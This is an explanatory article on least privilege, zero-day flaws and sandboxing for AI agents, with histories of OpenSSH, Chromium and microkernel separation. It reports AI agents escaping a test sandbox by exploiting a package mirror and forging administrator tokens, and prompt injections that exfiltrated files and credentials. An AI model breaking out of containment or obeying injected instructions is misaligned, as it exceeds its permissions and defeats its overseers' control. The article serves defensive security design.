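# Zero-day vulnerabilities and least privilege: does limiting an AI agent's permissions reduce risk when its software can be exploited?

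## What are a zero-day vulnerability and least privilege, and how do they apply to an AI agent?

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about, or has not yet been able to fix, when someone exploits it. Least privilege is the principle that each program and user should have only the access their task needs. Both ideas come from ordinary computer security and now also matter for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by running programs, editing files and contacting other services. The people who deploy an agent usually limit its permissions to reduce the harm that a mistake or an attack can do. However, the software that enforces those permissions can also have zero-day vulnerabilities.

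### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system was meant to forbid. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in code. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, defines the term as something that allows a security policy to be broken, even an unwritten one. Under this definition, the cause can be a programming error, a configuration choice, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between two systems. A test environment with faultless code is therefore still vulnerable if a network setting leaves internet access open.

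An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. People can know about a vulnerability for years before anyone finds a way to exploit it.

Official definitions of "zero-day" differ. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as an attack on a "previously unknown" vulnerability. VITA, Virginia's state IT agency, also includes flaws with no available fix in its glossary entry *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*. The wider definition is more useful to anyone relying on permission limits, because users are just as exposed when the maker knows about a flaw but can't yet fix it. Once the maker has disclosed the flaw and released a fix, it is a known flaw and no longer a zero-day, but attackers can still exploit it wherever the fix hasn't been installed.

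A recent case shows the stages in order. PHP is a programming language that powers about 70% of websites, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. Two related flaws had been in its code for more than a decade when they became public in October 2026 under the name PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the maintainers' account of one of them. An outside firm audited PHP in 2024, and a developer repairing one of the audit's findings noticed the first signs of a deeper problem in memory management. The developers suspected that an exploit might be possible but found no concrete route to one, so at that stage PHP had a vulnerability but no known exploit. Each fix they considered would have broken older programs, created a new way to crash servers, or forced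 changes on many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted over months. The Foundation calls this delay a structural failure.

That changed on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported remote code execution, meaning that an outsider could run programs on someone else's PHP server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The maintainers kept the reports private while they prepared a fix. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and the project released fixed versions the next day.

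Some attacks began before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October and reported mass activity soon after the fix appeared. A server attacked on 17 October faced a zero-day in the wider sense, although the maintainers had known about the root cause since 2024 and about a working exploit for two months.

From 21 October onwards, the danger to a server depended on whether its owner had installed the fix. A wave of mass hacks was "largely averted", in Whittaker's words, but versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, which lists fixed releases for versions 8.2 to 8.5. Even owners who updated on the first day may have remained partly exposed for another month, because one of the seven more critical vulnerabilities that PHP patched on 19 November arose from an incomplete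 fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

Arghire also noted that the November flaws would let an attacker run code with the privileges of the PHP worker, the process that handles web requests. How useful that is to the attacker depends on how the owner set up the server. A worker that can read only one website's files gives an attacker far less than one that can read every database on the machine.

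### Least privilege and its companion principles

*Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the idea of limiting a program in this way to Multics, an early multi-user system whose security mechanisms Jerome Saltzer described in 1974 together with five design principles. A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

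"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" uses an airline to show why people on one system need different access. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for certain flights. The airline may want to withhold that list from the reservation agent, so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

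Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also helps with auditing, because if few programs hold a privilege, investigators have few programs to check when someone misuses it. Neither reason assumes that the software is free of flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and that penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all found ways to get unauthorised access. They offered their principles as a way to make flaws fewer and less serious. They described the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer can use a violation to see where to look again.

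Four of the other principles are relevant to agents. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. This matters particularly in security because a mistake that opens a forbidden path does not show up in normal use, since normal users do not try such paths. Someone has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is practical only when there is little code. The trusted code, or trusted computing base, is the code that must work correctly for a security rule to hold.

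Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The enforcer, which is the software or hardware that makes this check, must reliably identify the source of each request, and a single route around it is enough to defeat the limit.

Separation of privilege means that a lock should need two keys where feasible, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. A company follows this principle when it lets an agent propose changes to its product but requires an engineer to approve them before release.

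The principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on. Any shared mechanism could pass information between its users, and a mistake in it can harm all of them. Agents often share the same package server and network gateway, and sometimes the same password.

### The parts of an agent system

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work on a user's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. For example, a coding agent at a software company might be allowed to edit one repository, which is a project's collection of code, and to install software packages through an internal mirror, a company server that supplies copies of public packages. Its only other permission is to upload changes to that repository, using one access token, a string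 that works like a password.

Suppose a user asks this agent to fix a bug. The model responds with text requesting a tool, for instance to open a file or run the project's tests. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, checks that request against the agent's permissions, runs the tool if they allow it, and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next request. The tools are programs, such as a file editor, a command line and a package installer. They run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that contains the repository and blocks access to the rest of the machine. Credentials, in this case the token, prove to other systems that the agent is allowed to use them. The mirror and the company's code-hosting site are supporting services that run outside the sandbox and answer requests from inside it. Everything in the sandbox depends on the host, meaning the physical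 machine and its operating system.

OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident describes a real system much like this. Each run in its research environment had its own container, a common kind of sandbox, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. It designed the environment so that containers would use internal package mirrors instead of contacting public package registries directly. Agents could then install what they needed with less direct access to the outside.

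Different parts enforce the coding agent's limits, and each limit rests on different code:

| Limit on the coding agent | What enforces it | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in one repository only | The sandbox | The sandbox software and the host's operating system |
| Run approved tools only, and ask the user before sensitive steps | The harness | The harness's permission check |
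| Get packages only through the mirror | A network filter outside the sandbox, together with the mirror | The filter's rules and the mirror's own code |
| Use the token on one repository only | The code-hosting site | The site's access check |
| Decline harmful or irrelevant requests | Only the model's training | The model's judgement, every time |

The last row differs from the rest because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, while a correct access check always gives the same answer to the same request. Nobody can prove that a model will always follow a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a check correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. They suggest that it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component. Training still reduces the number of bad requests that reach the other enforcers,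 but it does not replace them.

Agents also make it harder to decide what the least privilege is. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions in advance. An agent gets its task from the user's instructions, and the next instruction may change it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on a specific issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service, to report that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but it needs nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent still needs to read it but no longer needs to write. The coding agent's fixed list of permissions is therefore an approximation that suits a type of work and allows somewhat more than most individual tasks need.

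### Three threats

Three different things can go wrong for the coding agent, and permission limits work differently against each.

An outsider can exploit the software. For example, someone might publish a package that uses a zero-day to take over the installer when the agent installs it. The model may have behaved perfectly, and better training would not have helped. What the attacker can do next depends on what the installer could access and whether the barriers around it hold.

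An outsider can also mislead the agent by prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them. For example, a comment in the repository might tell the agent to delete half the project. This attack needs no flaw in the harness or the sandbox, because the agent is using access it already has. Prompt injection is also hard to rule out, since agents have to take some direction from what they read, such as a tool's documentation. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the difference between a useful adjustment and a harmful injection depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Least privilege limits the damage by restricting what an injected instruction can achieve. An order to delete another team's project fails if the agent's token does not grant access to that project.

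Finally, the agent may exploit software to finish its task, with no outsider involved. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, when they got out of a test environment while trying to solve the test. Unlike an outside attacker, who first has to get in, an agent starts inside the sandbox with a command line and legitimate access to the supporting services. The threats can also combine, for example when an attacker injects an instruction telling the agent to look for flaws.

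Prompt injection alone doesn't compromise the software that enforces an agent's permissions, but an exploit may. A broken limit can go unnoticed as long as the coding agent keeps to its task. If the agent never tries to reach the open internet, for example, a broken network filter gives the same result as a working one. The limit starts to matter when an attacker or the agent tries to get past it, and one way to do that is through a flaw in the code that enforces it.

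Saltzer and Schroeder's first model of a protected computer already has this problem. A supervisor program uses the same isolation hardware to keep users apart and to protect itself from them. An error in the supervisor can give an ordinary program the supervisor's powers. Similarly, a zero-day in the coding agent's sandbox could let the agent do more than its permissions allow, even though those permissions would still cover only one repository, one mirror and one token.

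## What does a permission limit still do when the software around it can be exploited?

A zero-day in one part of an agent system leaves some limits on the agent in place. What an attacker gains depends on which program has the flaw, what that program can reach, and which limits rely on it. For the coding agent, the flaw could be in a tool inside the sandbox, such as the package installer, or in a service the agent is allowed to use, such as the package mirror. It could also be in software that enforces the limits, such as the sandbox, or in a system the agent has no permission to use, such as the company's customer database.

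### A flaw in a tool inside the sandbox

When a malicious package takes over the installer, the attacker's code runs with the installer's access. It can read and change the repository, request packages from the mirror, and use the upload token if the installer can read the file that holds it. Most of the agent's limits still apply. The sandbox blocks access to files elsewhere on the machine, the network filter blocks connections to the attacker's server, and the code-hosting site rejects the token for any other repository.

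The harness's rules can't stop code running inside an approved tool, because the harness checks only the tool calls that the model requests. That code calls the operating system directly, so it bypasses both the list of approved tools and the user approval step. The operating system, and not just the harness, therefore needs to enforce the file and network limits. Anthropic built the sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, this way. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the limits cover every script, program and subprocess that a command starts. Anthropic's documentation lists malicious packages and vulnerable build scripts among the threats whose damage the sandbox limits.

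Tools often have more access than their job needs, and an attacker who exploits one gains that extra access too. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, compares two Unix commands that each copy one file into another. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two file names, so the program needs access to all of the user's files to open whichever ones the user names. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, so `cat` doesn't need access to the user's other files. On ordinary systems, it still runs with all of the user's access. An installer that works like `cp` can read the upload token even though installing a package doesn't require it.

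### A flaw in a service the agent may use

The package mirror needs an internet connection to fetch public packages. An attacker who takes over the mirror can use that connection and any credentials stored there, and may be able to alter packages that other machines install. The sandbox still limits the agent to one repository's files, and the code-hosting site still checks the token. But the rule against internet access no longer keeps the agent offline, even though nobody has changed it. According to OpenAI, its models got online this way in July 2026 from a test environment with no direct internet access.

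The rule fails because it limits the agent's permissions but not its authority. A permission is a right to act directly on something. Authority covers everything a program can cause, including through other programs that act on its requests. The distinction is central to capability security, an approach in which a program can use something only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) defined both terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formalized those definitions.

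Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with a password file. A program without permission to read the file can still learn its contents if a program with permission sends it copies. Similarly, the coding agent has no internet permission but has some internet authority even when everything works as intended, because it can name a public package and the mirror will download it. If the mirror also has a feature that fetches any web page on request, the agent has authority to read most of the public web. Miller and Shapiro say that least privilege could mean either least permission or least authority, and they call the difference "enormous".

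They also describe two ways to estimate how much authority a program could have. The cautious estimate is based only on which programs have permission to contact which others, and any of them might be hostile. The tighter estimate also takes into account what the programs in between do. By the cautious estimate, the coding agent could affect anything the mirror can reach. By the tighter estimate, it can only download packages, because that is all the mirror's code allows. An attacker who exploits a zero-day in the mirror can change what the mirror does, so the tighter estimate no longer holds. Anyone planning for unknown flaws should therefore list what each permitted service can reach, not only what it was designed to do.

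### Confused deputies

An attacker can also use a service's permissions while the service's code runs as written. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to save debugging output to a file and gave the billing file's name. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

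Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given request. Its code was correct when written and became unsafe only when the company gave it the extra permission. Hardy's solution was for the user to pass the compiler a capability, which both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it. A user without access to the billing file would have no such capability to pass. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

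An AI agent can be a confused deputy too. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines this failure as an agent accessing a resource for a user when the agent has permission to access it but the user does not. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks up the figures using its own administrative access.

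That definition covers a user who asks for too much, but the request can also come from someone who is not a user. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the request began with a stranger's email. Agents are especially prone to this, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

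The network filter in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload other files from the user's folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the upload through because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the sandbox "worked perfectly". Anthropic now regards approving an address as granting every function available there.

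Better permission rules alone can't close this gap. *DelegateGuard* (2026) presents a system in which an agent delegating work to another can pass on some or all of its own authority but can never add to it. This contains several kinds of misuse, including attempts to send data to unauthorised destinations. The paper also proves that no permission check that ignores the content and quantity of data can prevent a leak to a destination that is authorised and visible to outsiders. It recommends combining permissions with content monitoring. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's network filter restricts which sites a program can contact but does not otherwise inspect the traffic.

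### A flaw in the enforcer

If the flaw is in the coding agent's sandbox software, an attacker may gain control of the host. That could include other projects' files, other agents' work and any credentials stored on the machine. The limit to one repository's files then no longer applies, and neither do the harness's rules if the harness runs on the same host. The code-hosting site's check on the token still works because it runs elsewhere. The network filter also still works, but only if it runs on a different machine.

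Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out what an enforcer needs to be reliable. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but its existing defences were designed to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel considered a malicious user who, like the coding agent, already has legitimate access and can write and run programs.

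The panel's proposal was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. It has three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it, since an attacker who can change the check can remove it.
- It must run on every access, which Saltzer and Schroeder later called complete mediation. If it skips some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to be just as trustworthy.
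- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which is also the aim of economy of mechanism.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. Treating the whole operating system as the enforcer didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Several teams had also broken into it. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson concluded that every part of an operating system with unrestricted access to memory must be correct.

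A limit is therefore only as reliable as its trusted code. The coding agent's rule about one repository might be one line in a settings file, but a flaw in the sandbox software or the host's operating system may be enough to defeat it.

A check that runs too late also fails the second requirement. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings during start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed each flaw by delaying any use of the project's settings until the user had answered.

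### A flaw in a system beyond the sandbox

The coding agent has no permission to use the customer database. If the database server has a zero-day, an attacker who can reach it may bypass the database's own access rules and get the customer records and any credentials on the server. The limits on the agent are still intact, but they only help if they block the attacker's route to the database. The network filter stops an attack that comes straight from the sandbox, but not one that goes through the mirror, if the attacker has taken over the mirror and the mirror can contact the database.

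In 1972, Anderson observed that computers on a network tended to accept messages from one another as valid, so a malicious user who controlled one of them might compromise the rest. Permission limits on the other computers can still restrict what an attacker does there. In the July 2026 incident, one agent obtained a temporary credential for a server at the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported that the system refused the agent's attempts to use that credential for wider access.

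The table shows what one flaw in each place would mean for the coding agent.

| Where the flaw is | What an attacker gains | Limits that still hold | Limits that are void |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool in the sandbox (the package installer) | The repository, the mirror and any token the installer can read | The sandbox, the network filter and the site's check on the token | The harness's list of approved tools and its requests for approval |
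| A permitted service (the mirror) | The mirror's internet connection, stored packages and credentials | The sandbox's file limits and the site's check on the token | The rule against general internet access |
| The enforcer (the sandbox software) | The host, with its other files, agents and credentials | The site's check on the token, and the network filter if it runs elsewhere | The limit to one repository's files, and the harness's rules if it shares the host |
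| A system beyond the sandbox (the customer database) | That system's data and credentials | All limits on the agent, which help only if they block the route | The database's own access rules |

### Harness, operating system, hypervisor or remote server

A company can often choose which software enforces a given limit. The harness has the most information about a request, because it handles the model's tool calls and can prompt the user about them, but it is also the easiest enforcer to get around. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's careless click can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Neither requires a zero-day. Users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and they reviewed them less carefully as the requests accumulated.

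The operating system's limits apply to every program in the sandbox, whether or not the model asked to run it. However, those programs make requests directly to the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker inside the sandbox can probe the kernel for flaws. One serious flaw may void all the limits the kernel enforces.

A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system. An attacker who takes over one of those operating systems still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Anderson's 1972 study considered this design but noted that it might make sharing data too difficult for some uses. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic's engineers expect two of them to hold even if the agent gains full control of the operating system inside, because software outside the virtual machine enforces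 them. The other four depend on that operating system. One drawback is that a customer's security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

A remote server, such as the code-hosting site, is furthest from the attacker. Someone who fully controls the agent's machine still can't change the server's code or the scope it has recorded for a token. The July 2026 incident somewhat supports putting limits outside the agent's machine. One of OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked its internet access until it exploited the package service.

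A remote server has little information about where a request came from. Anthropic's servers, for example, can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another program that uses the same interface. To stop uploads to strangers' accounts, Anthropic therefore put a new proxy, a program that passes on network traffic, inside the virtual machine. The proxy forwards a request only if it carries that session's own token. It has the information that the servers lack, but an attacker who took over the virtual machine might be able to disable it.

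How well other people have tested the software also matters. In Anthropic's products, widely used components such as the hypervisor were dependable, and the piece that failed was a network proxy Anthropic had written itself. This is only one company's experience. Anderson also cautioned that a system isn't necessarily secure just because a team tried to break into it and failed.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

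An attacker who takes over a machine can copy any usable credential stored on it. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's training did little to prevent this because the instruction came from the user, as legitimate instructions do. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence was to put the credentials out of the agent's reach and block the outgoing traffic.

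A credential that isn't on a machine can't be stolen from it, whatever flaw the attacker uses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company applied this to a service that runs agents for customers. Originally, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic considered giving each token a narrower scope, but decided that this relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and the models keep getting more capable. It instead moved the credentials for outside tools to a vault outside the sandbox. When the agent calls a tool, a proxy fetches the credential from the vault and makes the call for the agent. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the cloud company Vercel offers similar protection with a firewall that adds credentials at the edge of the sandbox's network.

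The web version of Claude Code does much the same for a project's code, and the coding agent could use the same design. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is uploading to the right branch (working copy) of the project, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to the code-hosting site. An attacker inside the sandbox could still upload harmful code to that branch during the session, but could not steal the real token and use it later from another computer. The proxy becomes part of the trusted code, because a flaw in it could expose the token.

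A stolen signing key is more serious than a stolen token. Many servers issue tokens that state what the holder may do and carry a digital signature made with a secret key. The server checks the signature and then allows whatever the token permits. Anyone who has the key can sign a token with administrator rights, and the server will accept the forgery even though its check is working correctly. OpenAI's agents obtained such a key for the package service and used it to create administrator tokens. The owner has to replace the key, because an attacker who has it can make new tokens whenever old ones are cancelled. Checks on a remote server are therefore reliable only while the signing key is out of the attacker's reach, although systems that rely on a different key are unaffected.

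### Are permissions worthless, or exploits harmless?

An exploit often gives the attacker control of the flawed program, but a permission limit on that program still holds if the software enforcing it runs separately and has no flaw that the attacker can use. For example, an attacker who takes over the coding agent's installer can't give the token access to a second repository, because the code-hosting site controls that access. Taking over one program was nearly enough to remove the limits on it in GCOS III, where a flaw almost anywhere in a very large operating system could expose everything on the machine. The same is true of an agent whose tools, harness and credentials all share one container.

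But tight permissions do not make exploitation harmless. Anthropic came close to saying they do when it launched Claude Code's sandbox. *Beyond permission prompts* says that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". That would be true only if the software enforcing the permissions had no exploitable flaws, which nobody can guarantee for software of this size, and if an agent could cause only what its permissions list. The second condition failed in the Cowork uploads, where the sandbox enforced its rules correctly and the files still reached an attacker.

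Even if both assumptions held, an attacker could still cause harm using only the access the agent is permitted. The coding agent has permission to edit the company's product, so an attacker confined to that one repository could upload a harmful change. The damage would depend on whether the engineer who reviews the change notices the problem. Tighter permissions can't remove this risk without stopping the agent from doing its job.

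## What happened when real programs were split into parts with few privileges?

Several teams have designed widely used software on the assumption that an attacker will eventually take over part of it. They give few permissions to the part that handles untrusted data and give the remaining permissions to a separate part. The best-documented cases are OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. In both, the split would have contained most of the serious flaws that researchers checked. Most of this evidence comes from people judging whether a new design, often their own, would have contained old flaws, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

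### OpenSSH

An OpenSSH server has to accept connections from strangers. It also needs the powers of the superuser, the Unix account with full control of the machine, for instance to check passwords and to start a session under the right user's account. Originally, the process that read a stranger's messages held those powers for the whole connection, so a bug in it could give the stranger the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, explain how to split that process in two:

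1. For each new connection, the server starts a monitor, which keeps the superuser's powers. The monitor starts an unprivileged process, which gives up access to the file system and switches to an account with no special rights before it reads anything from the network.
2. The unprivileged process handles all communication with the outside. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor checks whether that request is valid at this stage of the login, carries it out and returns the result.
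3. The valid requests change as the login proceeds. At the start there are only two: one for public numbers used to set up encryption, and one for a signature that proves the server's identity. Next, the process can ask only whether a username is valid, and after that it can submit a password or another proof of identity. If it sends an invalid request, the monitor shuts down.
4. Once the user has logged in, the unprivileged process passes its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a replacement with that user's ordinary permissions. The replacement still needs the monitor for a few operations, such as opening a terminal.

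The unprivileged process never receives the server's secret key. It can only request a signature, much as a coding agent can send a request through a proxy that attaches a token the agent never receives.

An ordinary sandbox could not have set such precise limits. The operating system doesn't track whether someone has logged in to OpenSSH, so it would have to allow every operation that a logged-in user might need. The monitor checks the password itself, so it can base its limits on whether the user has logged in.

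Provos and colleagues counted about 26,000 lines of code, including outside libraries. After the split, 67.7% of those lines ran without special privilege. The monitor was about 900 lines. If bugs are spread evenly through the code, two thirds of new bugs would no longer give an attacker extra powers, though Provos and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. The split required changing about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000, and it caused no significant slowdown.

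The paper also examines five known flaws that could give an attacker superuser powers. Attackers could exploit three of them without an account on the server, while the other two required one. All five were in code that runs without special privilege after the split. One was in zlib, a compression library that other people maintain, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. Some of the five are a fairer test because they were unknown when the team built the split, so nobody could have designed around them. Still, five is a small sample, and none of the flaws was in the third of the code that kept its privileges.

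An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can still open local network connections, use up the machine's resources, or look for a bug in how the monitor handles requests. The design also depends on the operating system having no flaw that would let the attacker escape the unprivileged process. Even so, OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

### Chromium's renderer and browser process

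A browser is harder to split than a login server because it does far more with the data it receives. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes Google's approach. The renderer interprets page text, pictures and JavaScript code to produce images for the screen. This work is complicated and has a history of security bugs, so the renderer runs in a sandbox. A separate browser process handles files, saved passwords and network connections. Even for a website's small icon, the browser process does the downloading but leaves the decoding to a renderer, so someone who exploits the picture decoder gains only the renderer's access.

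The sandbox was meant to stop an attacker from installing lasting malware, stealing files or recording what the user types in other programs. To estimate how well it would work, Barth and colleagues took all 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari patched in the year to July 2008. They then asked which part of Chromium each one would have affected. The most serious were the 54 that let an attacker run code:

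- 38 (70%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox could contain them.
- 11 (20%) would have been in the browser process, outside the sandbox.
- 5 (9%) did not fit either part or lacked enough detail.

More sandboxing would have done little about the 11 vulnerabilities in the browser process. Eight of them arose because the browser poorly checked what it passed in calls to the operating system, and some part of the browser has to make those calls.

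These figures count flaws, not break-ins, and browser makers reported their bugs in different ways. At the time, Chromium also ran plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges, so a flaw in one could still let an attacker install malware.

A flaw in Chromium provided a more direct test. After building the sandbox but before the first public release, the developers learned that a bug in an outside library let a web page request data it had no right to see. The browser process refused requests for the user's files, but it fetched data from other websites because it could not distinguish those requests from the ones ordinary pages make.

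### One process per website

The 2008 design let the renderer act for every website. An attacker who took it over couldn't read the user's files but could get the saved passwords and cookies for every site. Cookies keep people logged in, so this could expose the user's email or bank account.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google narrowed that access. Each renderer process now handles pages from only one site. When a renderer requests cookies, passwords or other sensitive data, the browser process checks the request against that site. It does not rely on the renderer to identify the site, since an attacker may control the renderer. A malicious page that exploits its renderer should therefore be unable to get the cookies for the user's bank.

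The site isolation project became more urgent after researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit how processors work to read data that should be inaccessible. When two sites share a process, such an attack can leak one site's data to the other even if the browser has no bugs. Site isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code. It uses 9–13% more memory and slows page loading by less than 2.25%.

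Site Isolation still lets a compromised renderer get images and scripts from other sites, because web pages routinely include them. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says that the protection covers all sites on desktop computers, but on Android it covers only sites that users log in to.

### Getting out of the browser sandbox

An attacker who has exploited the renderer normally needs another flaw to take over the computer. For example, Rapid7's *CVE-2026-17991* (2026) describes a possible sandbox escape that only an attacker who had already compromised the renderer could use. Chromium rated the flaw's severity as low.

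The additional flaw is often outside the browser. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. All the browser sandbox escapes it examined relied on components of the operating system or the device's hardware, such as graphics software, rather than on general flaws in the sandbox itself. The trusted code for a browser sandbox therefore includes a lot of code that the browser's developers didn't write.

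Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 90 zero-days, a marked decrease from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues see this as a sign that browser defences are working. But they also think attackers have become better at hiding, so part of the decrease may come from attacks that went undetected. On phones, some attackers had to combine three or more flaws to get the access they wanted. Others used a single flaw to get into only one app or service, which is enough if it holds the data they want.

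The browser process has had serious flaws too. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that an AI system found a flaw that would have let a compromised renderer make the browser read local files. The flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years.

### Linux flaws and a very small kernel

Browser sandboxes rely on the operating system, so their protection depends partly on how much damage an operating system flaw can do. Linux runs its device drivers, file systems and network code inside the kernel, so a bug in any of them can compromise the whole machine. In 2018, the Linux kernel had about 26 million lines of code. A microkernel contains only the most basic functions, and everything else runs as separate programs with limited permissions. One microkernel, seL4, has about 9,000 lines, few enough that its developers were able to prove mathematically that the code matches its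 specification.

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, asked how much difference this design would make. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated "critical" as of late 2017 and imagined an operating system with the same features as Linux, built on seL4. For each flaw, they judged the effect on a security-sensitive application that needs the network, stored files and the screen. Two authors rated each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They had too little information to classify three of the flaws.

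| Effect on the application in the imagined system | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| None, with any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only stop a service from working | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as in Linux | 5 | 4% |

For example, a flaw in one wireless driver could give an attacker control of the Linux kernel, but in the imagined system the attacker would get only the driver's few permissions. A flaw in a touchscreen driver would still be critical there because the driver could reach hardware that an attacker could use to replace the software that starts before the kernel.

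Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure depends on judgements about a system that didn't exist. They assumed that its parts were properly isolated and that the application had been written to protect itself, for instance by encrypting its files, which they acknowledge is a best case. The count also omits any new bugs in the imagined system, because the sample contains only flaws found in Linux. The raters knew which answers would support their argument, and Heiser is one of seL4's developers. *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a blog post by a member of the team, calls the Linux type of design "fundamentally and irreparably broken". The paper's margin of error, about nine percentage points, accounts for the limited number of flaws but not for any bias in rating them.

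Some of the study's choices, such as assuming the worst plausible effect of each flaw, made its conclusion harder to reach. The study is good evidence that many kernel flaws would do less damage if drivers and other services ran separately, but the 96% figure is much less certain. A small kernel isn't enough by itself. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that commercial microkernel systems, including QNX, have had critical vulnerabilities.

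### Bernstein's objection

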